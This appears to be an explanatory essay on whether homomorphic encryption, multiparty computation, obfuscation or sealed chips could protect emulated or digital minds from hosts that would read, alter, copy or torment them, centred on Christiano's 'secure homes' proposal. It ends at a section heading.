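# Running a mind under homomorphic encryption or multiparty computation on untrusted hosts

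## What a host can do to a mind it runs

A digital mind is a mind that runs as a program. It could be an emulated human brain, meaning a computer model that reproduces one person's brain in enough detail to go on thinking as that person would, or an artificial system with mental states of its own. No human brain emulation exists, and nobody has established that any present AI system has mental states, so work on the subject is still preparatory. The subject interests people because such a mind would be held in computer memory, and the host, meaning whoever controls the hardware, can ordinarily read, change and copy anything in that memory.

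The fear is that a host will abuse the minds it runs. *Digital minds must be protected from torture*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that some people will treat the digital minds on their own computers horrifically unless something prevents them. In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) worries that somebody could obtain his code and run a great many copies of it in horrible conditions. Laws and contracts could forbid this, but a mind may outlast the people who signed the contract. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, argues that a provider's promise doesn't protect ordinary customer data against a takeover, new terms of service or a break-in. De Poorter has an interest in the argument because he runs Belfort, a company that sells encrypted computing. His argument applies with more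 force to data that make up a person.

Cryptography might also protect a mind by making abuse infeasible no matter who owns the machine. The two techniques that get most of the attention are fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, and secure multiparty computation, which divides the work among several hosts so that none of them sees the whole. How much either would help depends on what a host can do to a mind and which of those powers the technique removes.

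### The mind as a repeated step

*Secure homes for digital people* describes a long-running program as a single step that the computer repeats:

(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

Here S[t] is the state at step t, meaning all the data that make up the mind at that moment, including its memories, the strengths of the connections between its neurons and its current activity. The term input[t] stands for whatever reaches the mind from outside during the step, such as a camera image or a line of text. The program C takes the state and the input and computes the next state, S[t+1], together with output[t], which is whatever the mind says or does. The computer then feeds S[t+1] back into C for the next step.

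In a language model, C is one pass through the network, which produces one more token (a word or piece of a word). The state is the model's fixed weights and a growing cache of the conversation so far. An emulated brain would have a far larger state. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed for a human-scale simulation at roughly 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes). The steps would also be short, and if each one covered a millisecond, about the length of a nerve impulse, one day of life would take 86.4 million of them.

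On an ordinary computer, the host can read and change every term in the equation. S[t] is stored in memory as plaintext, so the host can read it and, with good enough tools, find out what the mind remembers. It can edit S[t] to remove a memory or strengthen a connection. It can also leave S[t] alone and replace C with a different program, for example one that keeps the mind frightened or makes it agree to whatever it hears. It can copy S[t] to a second machine, creating a second mind with the same past. It can restore S[t] long after the mind has moved on and run it again with different inputs. Because the host supplies input[t], it can forge a letter from a friend or a whole false world. It can also slow the steps down or stop them.

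Several of these powers leave no trace in the mind's state. The equation does not include elapsed time, so if the host waits a century between steps, S[t+1] is the same as it would have been without the wait. The mind learns of the gap only when a later input includes the date, which the host also supplies. Rewinding is as hard to detect, because S[t] holds no record of how many times it has been run. A mind that receives a question cannot tell whether it is being asked for the first time or whether the host has already tried a thousand other wordings on the same saved state and kept the one that worked.

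### Four guarantees

A mind on an untrusted host might want four things. Confidentiality means the host cannot learn the mind's state. Integrity means the host can move the mind from S[t] only to the state that C gives, which rules out edits and substituted programs. A single timeline, a phrase from *Secure homes for digital people*, means nobody copies the mind or returns it to an earlier state without its permission. Availability means the mind keeps running at a tolerable speed.

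Encrypting a mind so that its host cannot read it does not stop the host from copying it. The host can duplicate the encrypted file without knowing what it contains, and then run both copies. Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021) was an early call for work on the problem by a self-described amateur. It treated preventing copying as separate from preventing access, and suggested special hardware to prevent copying.

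Other guarantees also depend on confidentiality, because a host that obtains the mind's state in plaintext can start an unprotected copy elsewhere, and the guarantees that cover the original don't extend to that copy. The loss is also permanent, since a mind can't replace leaked memories the way a person can replace a leaked password. Confidentiality therefore has to hold for as long as anyone keeps an old ciphertext (the encrypted form of the data), which for a mind could be a very long time.

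False inputs do not fit neatly into this scheme, because perfect integrity ensures only that C runs correctly on whatever inputs arrive, even if they are false. A mind can defend itself in part by asking for digital signatures, which only the holder of a particular secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The check works only if the host cannot tamper with the mind's copy of the public key or with the checking code, so it presupposes integrity. Signatures would work for messages from known correspondents but would do little for general sights and sounds.

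### The techniques and what each one offers

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute on encrypted data and obtain an encrypted result without the secret key. For example, a user can encrypt 4 and 5, have a stranger add the two ciphertexts, and decrypt the sum to get 9. In *EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025), a client encrypts a chatbot query, the cloud machine runs the language model on the encrypted query, and only the client can decrypt the answer. According to Math ∩ Programming's *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026), the machine running the program gains no information about the inputs, the outputs or any intermediate value, provided that nobody has broken the cryptography. If the program is a mind, the intermediate values would include its thoughts.

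Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without seeing each other's data. It usually splits each value into secret shares, random-looking pieces that reveal the value only when enough of them are combined. Help Net Security's *Researchers build an encrypted routing layer for private AI inference* (2026) explains that the servers must not share information with each other. If enough of the hosts collude by pooling their shares, they can read everything.

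Verifiable computation lets a weak checker confirm that a stronger machine ran the agreed program correctly. The machine returns a short proof with its result, and checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. Verifiable computation does not by itself hide the state from the machine running the program. It also detects tampering but does not prevent it, so someone other than the host has to check the proofs and be able to act when one fails.

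Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a way to publish a runnable program while hiding how it works, including any keys stored in it. The formal definition is narrower. It requires that when two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have shown that this property is enough to build many other cryptographic tools. Christiano's proposal uses iO to make a controller with a secret key hidden inside, which decrypts the mind's state, runs one step and encrypts the state again before the host sees it.

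A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor. The manufacturer guarantees that the machine's operator cannot read it, a protection that relies more on the chip's construction than on mathematics. Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*, a French report on private chatbots, describes services on TEEs as performing almost like ordinary ones. It also notes that a malicious employee or anyone with physical access to the server can exploit flaws in TEEs, as the research project TEE.fail demonstrated. This danger may be remote for a company that rents space in a reputable data centre, but it is the main one for a digital mind that needs protection from its host, because the host has physical access to the server.

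The table gives what each technique offers in principle, leaving aside cost and faulty implementation.

| Technique | Confidentiality | Integrity | Single timeline | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE | Yes, against anyone without the secret key | No | No | No |
| MPC | Yes, unless too many hosts collude | Yes, in versions that catch cheating hosts | Yes, while enough hosts refuse to repeat old steps | In part: some versions survive the loss of a few hosts |
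| Verifiable computation | No | Yes, if someone other than the host checks | No | No |
| iO | Yes | Yes, if the hidden program checks a signature on each state | No | No |
| TEE | Yes, if the chip resists its own operator | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, with a counter that nobody can reset | No |

Plain FHE guarantees only confidentiality. A host that can apply C to a ciphertext can also apply some other program, and nothing in the encryption marks the result as illegitimate. Obfuscation can prevent this substitution, because the sealed controller can sign each state it produces and reject any state without a valid signature. But obfuscation cannot stop the host from rewinding the mind to an earlier state. The old state still has a valid signature, and the controller is only software that the host can run as often as it likes, with no record of which states it has already processed. Preventing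 rewinding requires something outside the host's control to keep count of the states, such as a tamper-resistant chip or another party that the mind trusts.

Cryptography can limit what a host learns or passes off as a correct result, but it can't force the host to keep computing. Even for its strongest scheme without trusted hardware, *Secure homes for digital people* concedes that an operator could still end the mind early. Spreading the work over several hosts prevents any one of them from stopping it, but enough of them together still can. A backup with a second host would also help, but somebody could run that copy, so the mind might no longer have a single timeline.

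### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody can yet test any of this on an emulated brain. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs through the same internal dynamics, and they require a whole-brain emulation to cover at least 95% of the neurons. They found that no one had recorded the activity of every neuron in any organism's brain, even a worm's. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapses, the contact points between neurons, was about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

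The nearest claim comes from the company Eon Systems, which says it has connected an emulation of over 125,000 fruit fly neurons to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The brain model builds on research from 2024, and Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body, when the report appeared. Others have since made fly brains "play" video games. Mineault (2026) examined those demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. A wiring diagram records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is or how long its signal takes, so modellers have to guess or fit those numbers.

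The practical evidence therefore comes from encrypted language models, and the rest from theory. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* warns against confusing language models with brains, since a language model may finish a sentence as a person would while working quite differently. Scale matters more than resemblance here, though, and a language model is a large neural network whose performance on encrypted data engineers can measure. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveys 20 systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters under CKKS, an FHE scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. Encrypted runs took about ten thousand times as long as plaintext ones. Only a fifth of the systems kept the entire prompt encrypted while running a standard model that had not been retrained or altered.

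The most accessible example is Bel-0, which Belfort opened to the public on 30 November 2026. De Poorter reports that it runs Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, on eight high-end graphics processors at about two tokens per second. The computation runs on encrypted data, but Clubic explains that Belfort can read users' conversations because it stores their keys. All visitors share one set of keys, since creating a set takes an hour. FHE keeps data from a host only while someone else holds the key, so protecting a digital mind this way would require deciding who that should be.

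These systems differ from a protected mind in two further ways. First, they encrypt the user's question but not the model. The weights of Llama 3.1 are public, and the matrices of connection strengths in the small demonstration network that Math ∩ Programming describes are not private either. A mind's connection strengths are part of its state, and a host that could read them would know a good deal about the mind. Second, the encrypted state is short-lived. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a limit of 513 tokens for prompt and answer together, after which Bel-0 keeps no history. In a brain emulation with millisecond steps, 513 steps would cover about half a second.

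## The case for encryption: Christiano's secure homes for digital people

The case for encrypting digital minds begins with theft, since someone who steals a digital person's code once can run copies of it indefinitely. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano conveys this fear by referring readers to *Lena*, a short story by qntm about a man whose brain scan passes among strangers who put copies of him to work. Courts and police would struggle with such a crime, since shutting down one server leaves copies running on others, and outsiders might never learn that those copies exist.

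Christiano therefore looked for a protection that stays with the code and still works after an adversary has obtained the whole program. He wanted digital people to control their own surroundings and sensations, and he wanted to stop others from rewinding or duplicating them without permission. He relied on cryptography alone to give them that control, but added separate mechanisms against rewinding and duplication, most of which need trusted hardware or a trusted outsider.

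### Earlier versions of the idea

Eckersley and Sandberg had already connected the dangers of brain emulation with computer security in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). They concluded that the risk depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. They argued that developing the technology in the open makes it safer if operators can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if computers are hopelessly insecure. Much of their concern was with the effect on human geopolitics. The philosopher Chomanski later examined how emulations themselves are vulnerable to suffering and what might protect them, treating humanlike and animal-like minds separately.

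In January 2017 Jason Resch posted a thought experiment about encrypting the mind itself to an online discussion group. Any program that simulates a brain step by step amounts to a long series of additions and multiplications, and FHE can carry out both. Resch could therefore give a stranger his encrypted brain state, have the stranger run a year's worth of steps, and decrypt the result to find his own brain a year older. He mainly wanted to know whether anyone would be conscious during that year. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) also starts from a simplified form of FHE, and uses it to argue that mind uploading will generally fail to reproduce the original person's consciousness.

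In April 2021, Dragonsphere Report proposed "encrypted consciousness" to protect minds from abuse in "hell simulations". One reader, who said he had built a prototype of an encrypted neural network for the US Department of Defense, warned that homomorphic encryption either restricts the available mathematics or "takes a million years". Christiano published *Secure homes for digital people* on his blog, The Sideways View, on 10 October 2021.

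Resch's version leaves open who should hold the secret key. A man who sends his brain state away and waits at home for its return can keep the key himself, but a person who lives permanently on the host has no body or computer elsewhere in which to keep it. Christiano proposes hiding the key inside the program that runs the person.

### The home

Encrypting only the brain would leave the host in control of everything the brain perceives. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* explains that an emulated brain needs a simulated body and environment, because a brain builds its model of the world from the senses and could not work properly without them. A host that controls the environment could torment a person without reading or altering their memories.

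Christiano's remedy is to put the person's environment, which he calls the home, inside the protected program with them. The occupant controls every detail of the home and decides whether and how to receive messages from outside. A letter might arrive as text or as a visitor in the room. The occupant can also enter a virtual world on somebody else's server, but they set limits on what that server can make them experience and can always retreat. The home has private storage that nobody can tamper with, and the occupant can pause for any length of time, or permanently.

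Two people in separate secure homes could still meet through a call that felt to both like sitting in the same room, with each home rendering the other person from the messages it receives. They could recognise each other by digital signatures, since each keeps a secret signing key where no host can reach it. Somebody who controlled the connection could cut it, but couldn't listen in or impersonate either person without obtaining a key.

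Christiano thinks the home could use terabytes of memory and teraflops of computing (trillions of operations per second) before it significantly raised the cost of running a humanlike mind. If the host refuses the resources the home requests, the home can be set to pause until they become available.

### The controller step by step

Standard iO applies to a circuit, a fixed arrangement of logic gates that takes an input of a set size, produces an output and stops. This makes it difficult to seal a person and a home together with iO, because a life has no fixed length. Christiano's solution is to obfuscate a circuit for a single step and let the host run it repeatedly.

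In the notation of the previous section, C is the program that computes one step, and it now covers the home as well as the person. Whoever prepares the mind first generates a secret key, sk. They then encrypt and sign the starting state S[0], which gives a protected version, S′[0]. Next they write a controller, C′, that contains both C and sk, and they obfuscate it. The host receives S′[0] and the obfuscated controller. To run one step of the person's life, it feeds the controller the current protected state, S′[t], and whatever input has arrived from outside. The controller then does the following:

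1. It checks that S′[t] carries a valid signature made with sk, and refuses to go on if it doesn't.
2. It decrypts S′[t] with sk to recover S[t].
3. It applies C to S[t] and input[t], which gives the next state, S[t+1], and output[t].
4. It encrypts S[t+1] and signs it, which gives S′[t+1].
5. It returns S′[t+1] and output[t] to the host.

The host saves S′[t+1] and uses it for the next step. It can read output[t], which is whatever the person has chosen to send out of the home, though two friends could encrypt their messages to each other first. The person has secrecy because their thoughts and memories exist in plaintext only between the second and fourth operations, inside the controller, where the obfuscation is supposed to hide them.

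The signature protects the state's integrity. If the host changes some of the bits in S′[t] to make its resident more obedient, the signature no longer matches and the controller rejects the state. The host cannot build its own state because it cannot sign one. If it replaces C with a different program, that program has no key and cannot decrypt the state. Because the controller checks the signature before it decrypts anything, it never runs an altered state, and the host cannot learn about the mind by making small changes and watching how the person reacts.

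The controller does all the decrypting and signing itself, so the person doesn't have to remember the key or trust a company or relative with it. This is an advantage over today's encrypted chatbots, whose users must either keep a key on their own machines or, as with Bel-0, let the provider keep it. The person is vulnerable until the obfuscation is finished, because somebody's computer contains both the key and an unprotected copy of them. Christiano says only that he would distribute the obfuscated home and "hopefully destroy any unprotected copies of myself".

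Christiano doesn't prove that the construction is secure. The formal definition of iO concerns pairs of programs that behave identically, and it doesn't directly guarantee that a key inside a program will stay secret. Proving that takes a further argument, which he leaves to the reader as an easy exercise, though he jokes that those words are especially hazardous in cryptography. He also describes attacks that would remain even if the mathematics held. An adversary could send the home trillions of malicious inputs in search of a software bug that leaks the person's code. He thinks this would be fatal with current software engineering unless the home were extremely simple, but he expects that in the long run a secure home will be easier to write than fast enough cryptography. An adversary might also persuade the person to hand over their own code. One defence is for people to give up the ability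 to inspect it.

Even an imperfect home might prevent abuse by making it unprofitable. A commenter on *Secure homes for digital people* gives the example of a cheap hosting service that secretly makes its money by forcing residents to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. If the residents' homes let them ignore such demands, and some further device prevents rewinding, the owner has no reason to take them in. I find this the most persuasive part of the case, 

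because it would work even on hosts that nobody ever inspects.

### The cheaper version

Obfuscating the whole person and home would be far too slow. Christiano puts the slowdown at "more like a factor of 10000000000" than a factor of 10. If a mind ran at biological speed without obfuscation, a ten-billion-fold slowdown would stretch one second of its experience over about 317 years. He expects further research to reduce the slowdown, but probably not by enough.

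He therefore suggests obfuscating only a small controller and using faster methods for the rest. The host would run the brain simulation under FHE, computing each new state without seeing it, and would use verifiable computation to produce a short proof that it had run the right program. The controller would check the proof and decrypt only what the person wants to send out. Because such proofs are quick to check, the slow, obfuscated part of the system would stay small even for a very large brain.

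Both faster methods are necessary, because FHE provides only secrecy and the proof provides only integrity. Christiano hopes to reduce the overhead further by exploiting the structure of the task. Nearly all the computation is brain simulation, and the host can safely know that as long as it can't learn the state of the brain. A brain simulation also probably has low circuit depth, meaning few of its operations have to wait for the results of others, which makes it easier to encrypt and verify.

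| Part of the system | Christiano's guess at the slowdown |
|---|---|
| Person and home entirely under iO | About 10 billion times |
| FHE, once the technology matures | 100 to 1,000 times, "if I had to guess" |
| Proving that the host ran the right program | Perhaps closer to 2 times than to 100 |
| Hiding the brain's state with methods designed for brain simulation | 2 times would not surprise him |
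| The whole system | 2 times would not surprise him, but 10 or 10,000 is also "quite plausible" |

These figures are guesses, and Christiano doesn't derive them. If FHE ends up with a slowdown of 100 to 1,000, a system that runs the brain under FHE can't reach his most hopeful figure, a total slowdown of 2. That would require inventing a faster way to hide a brain simulation, and he doesn't describe one. Encrypted language models still have slowdowns of around 10,000, well above even his guess for FHE.

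Christiano expects the computational overhead to fall far enough to protect some digital people this way, but probably never most of them, and he hopes the others will have different reasons to feel secure. The comments under the post are more doubtful. One describes the proposal as a fun cryptography problem and possible material for science fiction, and another calls keeping physical control of one's own hardware "plan A". LessWrong featured the post with a notice that the schemes were unlikely ever to become practical, for reasons Christiano had given in the comments.

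### Where obfuscation stands

The whole proposal depends on iO. Even the version that needs less computation requires an obfuscated controller. Christiano wrote soon after a 2020 breakthrough, when cryptographers showed how to build iO from assumptions that other researchers considered reasonable. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) called this an amazing theoretical result but nowhere near practical, with simple calculations taking several days.

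Researchers have since begun to write working code. The most visible effort is by Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte program. Four bits allow only 16 inputs, so a table of 16 answers could replace that program.

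Even that code was incomplete, according to Suegami (2025) in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*. It encrypted a key stored in the program but not the whole circuit, the team could not prove that the design of one component was secure, and the security settings may have been too optimistic.

The theory behind the code has advanced faster. Many iO schemes start from functional encryption, in which a special key lets its holder learn the result of one particular program on encrypted data and nothing else. Turning functional encryption into iO used to require a slow chain of encryptions, one for each bit of input. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, replace the chain with matrix multiplications and estimate that this makes the conversion at least 2^118 (more than 10^35) times faster. The size of that speed-up mostly reflects how impractical the older method was.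 The conversion now accounts for a negligible share of the estimated running time, but the functional encryption itself still takes a lot of computation, and the June 2026 revision of the paper still describes iO as "far from practical".

Security is at least as serious a problem as speed. *Diamond iO* relies on lattices, as FHE does. Cryptographers favour lattices because they expect them to resist quantum computers, which matters for a mind whose old ciphertexts must stay secret for centuries. However, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report that every current lattice-based candidate for iO relies on new, non-standard assumptions, and that many of those assumptions are known to be false. *Diamond iO* introduces another new assumption. Its designers explain why a known attack doesn't apply to it, but researchers have had little time to look for other attacks.

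The size of a mind creates a further difficulty. Jain and Jin point out in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence* that in the known general constructions, the security proof weakens exponentially as the program's input gets longer. In Christiano's original design, the controller's input includes the person's entire encrypted state, which is 8 million billion bits for a one-petabyte human brain emulation. PSE's roadmap, *Machina iO*, set a target of 64 bits for the third quarter of 2026 and gave overall progress as 10%. The less computationally demanding version would do much better because its controller could work with a short digital fingerprint of the state, but a standard fingerprint is 256 bits long, and the input would also have to include the proof.

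Cryptographers are also trying to obfuscate long-running programs directly. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that handles inputs of any length and needs a weaker form of iO than earlier methods did. Its guarantee covers only pairs of programs whose equivalence can be proved in a particular formal system, so anyone who used the method for a mind would have to show that the security argument fits within that system.

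The closest current counterpart to the less computationally demanding version of Christiano's proposal is *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025). Suegami and Bottazzi, who have no apparent interest in digital minds, want Ethereum to run programs on private data. They object to existing FHE designs because these depend on a committee whose members hold shares of a secret and might collude. They instead combine FHE and short proofs with a single obfuscated circuit, called root iO, that can serve any number of different programs. In a 2025 talk, Suegami describes the last stage of the work as checking proofs and decrypting FHE results inside an obfuscated circuit, which is what Christiano's small controller would have to do. Suegami traces the technique to a 2013 paper.

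Root iO would also reduce the danger while the key exists outside the controller. Several parties could perform the obfuscation jointly, and the secret would be safe as long as at least one of them was honest. A digital person could therefore have several unrelated organisations create the controller without having to trust any particular one. The person would still need a safe way to encrypt their first state and erase the original. Suegami and Bottazzi say that the remaining problems are now concrete engineering ones, provided their security assumptions hold. These include finding a practical way to prove that a host has carried out an FHE computation correctly, and an efficient way to check such proofs inside the obfuscated circuit.

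## The case against relying on it: cost and control

Even if cryptographers solve the remaining problems with obfuscation, an encrypted mind may cost more to run than anyone will pay, and its host will still own the machine. People who like the idea raise both doubts. Christiano, who proposed cryptographic homes in *Secure homes for digital people*, expects them to stay too expensive for most digital people. The most detailed objections about control come from readers who worked through his proposal in the comments.

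### What secrecy costs

The engineers who build encrypted language models do not claim that the models are ready for everyday use. Al Badawi and colleagues call the technology "operationally impractical for many human-facing applications" until the speed gap narrows, even though they all work at Duality Technologies, which sells encrypted computing.

Some builders save money by encrypting only part of the conversation. Park, Park and colleagues, in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, judge it impractical to encrypt everything, because chatbots now take in long conversations, retrieved documents and images along with the latest question. In their example, a user looking for a tea house in Taipei first discusses with the model in plaintext what sort of place would suit, and turns on encryption only to say which street they will be near and when. The system handles 128 encrypted tokens of input.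 On eight graphics cards, it takes 15 seconds to produce the first token of a reply and about a second for each one after that.

A mind could not easily save computation in this way. Anything a computer calculates from a ciphertext is also a ciphertext, so it has to do the faster plaintext work before it uses the first secret. The tea drinker has only one secret and can save it for last, but a mind's memories and connection strengths are private from its first step, and almost everything it later perceives or thinks depends on them.

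These costs support an economic argument that has no particular author. Suppose a mind pays for its own computing at a price proportional to running time. At the ten-thousandfold overhead of today's encrypted language models, the money for one day of encrypted life would buy about 27 years of unencrypted life. The mind could accept running slowly on an ordinary amount of hardware, and it would not feel the delay, but about 27 years would pass for its unencrypted friends during each day it experienced.

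Competition makes the problem worse for minds that work for a living. Programs are easy to copy, so employers could keep adding cheap workers until the pay for a task fell close to the cost of running the cheapest mind able to do it. A worker paid so little could not afford even a modest overhead. Christiano's most hopeful guess for his whole system, a twofold slowdown, would still double that worker's costs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, claim that most operators of language models go without protection when it halves a machine's output. They offer no survey to support this, and their employer, Confidential.ai, probably benefits from the comparison, but the incentive they describe is plausible.

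The argument is weaker for minds that don't depend on wages, such as a retired person with savings. A law requiring protection for every digital mind would also remove the advantage of running unprotected, though protected minds might still lose work to AI systems that have no experiences to protect. The overhead also falls on whoever runs the mind, including a thief who obtained only an encrypted copy.

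Research into protection also takes effort that could go to other work. One commenter on Christiano's post thinks that any work done now is probably wasted, because a superintelligent AI that shared human values could later find a better solution or prevent people from tampering with one another. This assumes that such an AI gains that much power before anybody runs digital minds on hostile machines.

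### Sealed chips as the cheaper rival

If FHE requires too much computation, a mind could run in a TEE instead, a sealed area of a processor. The chip computes on plaintext inside this area, so most of the overhead comes from protecting the traffic between chips. On Nvidia's B200 processors, Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 1 to 3% for well-configured language models and 30 to 40% with standard software. Results for the older H100 vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a performance loss of 4 to 8%, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that unprotected machines produced 18 to 21% more text per second. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, favours TEEs for large-scale use today, followed by TEEs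 combined with cryptography and, in the long term, FHE.

A TEE replaces trust in the host with trust in a chip maker, but the host can still attack the chip. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's memory and its slot and records the traffic. They used it to extract the key an Intel processor uses to prove that its TEE is genuine. A host with such a key could persuade a mind's relatives to send the mind to a machine without a TEE.

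In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no fix because it considers physical attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) takes the same position. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat TEEs are supposed to counter. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) also question whether TEEs on company servers solve the privacy problem.

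### What secrecy leaves to the host

A host that cannot read a mind still controls whether it runs, what inputs it receives and how many copies of it exist. Those powers may matter more to the mind than its privacy does, just as most people would rather have a stranger read their diary than be tortured, imprisoned or killed.

A host could cause an encrypted mind pain without being able to read it. In many FHE systems, anyone can encrypt data with a public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. A host could therefore encrypt any sensory signals it chose and feed them to the mind. Encryption would discourage a host that wanted the mind's knowledge or labour, because the mind's output would be encrypted too. It would do little to discourage a cruel host, and it would keep a kind one from noticing that something had gone wrong. A host that held the only up-to-date copy of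 the mind's state could also demand a ransom from the mind's family without reading any of its memories.

Christiano's home offers a better defence against hostile inputs because its occupant can shut them out. But a commenter asks whether a forced retreat into the home would be solitary confinement. Others reply that even if the host cut off calls to friends, the occupant could invite guests or create companions, perhaps including a modified copy of themselves. A guest who moved in would have to trust the occupant completely or bring their own cryptographic protection. The second layer would multiply the overhead, so if each layer slowed its contents tenfold, the guest would run a hundred times slower than normal. A captive occupant would also have to receive the guest's code through the host, who could substitute somebody else. Companions the occupant created would avoid these problems,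 though not everyone would find them a substitute for friends.

Encrypted computation does not prevent the host from stopping a mind for good. One commenter argues that if a protected mind refuses to serve a hostile host, the host has no reason to run it or even to keep its state. Protection would then help only against someone willing to enslave a mind but not to delete it, and the commenter doubts many such people exist. The reply is that never running is better than running under coercion.

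How well encryption protects a mind depends on whether the mind also exists elsewhere. Suppose a thief steals an encrypted copy of someone who is living safely on another machine. If the thief sees no profit in the copy and never runs it, it has no experiences and the original loses nothing, so the encryption has worked. But if a hostile host has the only current copy, encryption can't stop the host from deleting it and killing the person. The case for encryption is therefore much stronger against thieves than against a mind's regular host.

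Backups would not easily close this gap, because a rule that stops a host from restarting an old state also stops a rescuer from doing so. In the trusted-hardware version of Christiano's scheme, according to one commenter, a rescuer could bring a backup up to date only by replaying exactly the inputs the lost mind had received since the backup was made. A hostile host would be unlikely to hand those over. Trusted outsiders could instead certify that the main copy was gone and permit a fresh start from the backup, but the person would lose everything that had happened since, which the commenter imagines could be ten years. More frequent backups would reduce the loss, but sending a full copy of a one-petabyte mind over a 100-gigabit-per-second line would take about 22 hours.

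The commenter who doubts that many adversaries would hesitate to delete a mind also suggests having an outside agency check that every mind is running and punish hosts that cannot show this. Hosts might have to prove that each mind is getting computing time and that they hold a recent version of its state.

Another unattributed argument is that if such an agency can inspect every host and punish the abusive ones, it may be able to prevent most abuse without any encryption. However, it can inspect only the machines it knows about, so it could miss a stolen copy on a private computer, which is the case Christiano designed his home for. The agency and encryption would protect against different dangers, so a mind that could afford both would have reason to want them.

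### Where the two sides disagree

Neither doubt is a reason to leave a mind in plaintext when encryption is affordable. They are reasons not to depend on encryption alone, and their weight turns on six questions:

1. Can FHE run a mind for a whole lifetime? Each operation increases the noise in a ciphertext, the small random error that hides the message, and too much noise destroys the message. The host must therefore keep refreshing the mind's state without ever seeing it.
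2. Could several hosts run a mind together without colluding? Hosts with rival interests might keep one another honest, but they would have to do so for as long as their old data could reveal the mind.
3. How far will the cost fall, and how soon? An overhead of two might suit a mind with savings, while one that competes for work might need an overhead of a few per cent.
4. Can a host edit, copy or rewind a mind that it cannot read, and could anything outside its control stop it?
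5. How much can a host learn from the messages that enter and leave a mind, and from the timing of its computation?
6. Is an encrypted mind conscious, and who could check on it? If encryption removed consciousness, there would be nobody left to protect. If it did not, it could hide suffering from people who would want to help.

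## How fully homomorphic encryption would run a mind

A host can run a mind under FHE for a lifetime only if it can apply the same program to an encrypted state millions of times a day without destroying the message inside. A cipher simple enough to work by hand shows why this is difficult.

### A cipher with three-digit numbers

All arithmetic in this cipher is modulo 1000, so only the last three digits of a result count. The secret key is 7. The messages are the digits 0 to 9, and the user multiplies each one by a scale of 100 to leave some space between them. To encrypt a message m, the user picks a random number a and gives the host the pair

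(a, 7a + 100m + small error)

Suppose the user encrypts 2, with a = 123 and an error of 1. Since 7 × 123 is 861, the second number is 861 + 200 + 1 = 1062, and dropping the thousand leaves 62. The ciphertext is (123, 62). Encrypting 3 with a = 456 and an error of −2 gives (456, 490).

The host can add these pairs without the key, and the sum is (579, 552). To decrypt the sum, the user subtracts 7 × 579 = 4053 from 552 and gets −3501, which is 499 modulo 1000. The nearest hundred is 500, so the answer is 5. The host has added 2 and 3 without learning either number or the total.

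The user got 499 instead of 500 because the two errors, 1 and −2, added up to −1. The total error is called noise, and decryption works as long as it stays below 50 in either direction. Beyond that, the user rounds to the wrong hundred and reads the wrong message.

Anyone could break this cipher by trying all thousand keys. Real schemes use a key made of many secret numbers, so an attacker who knows some of the messages gets a list of slightly wrong equations with many unknowns. Finding the secret numbers from these equations is called the learning-with-errors problem (LWE). *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev, 2024, revised from a 2005 paper) introduced it. If the equations were exact, a computer could solve them by the school method of adding and subtracting equations until only one unknown remains. When the equations contain errors, each step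 also combines those errors, and by the end they hide the answer. For the simplest version of the problem, which uses arithmetic modulo 2, Regev calculates that this method guesses a secret bit correctly very slightly more than half the time, so an attacker would have to repeat it a number of times that grows exponentially with the length of the key.

The security of FHE schemes in use today depends on the assumption that nobody can feasibly solve the learning with errors (LWE) problem or a more structured version of it. The noise that stops an attacker also limits the host's computation, because it grows as the host computes.

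### Why multiplication is harder than addition

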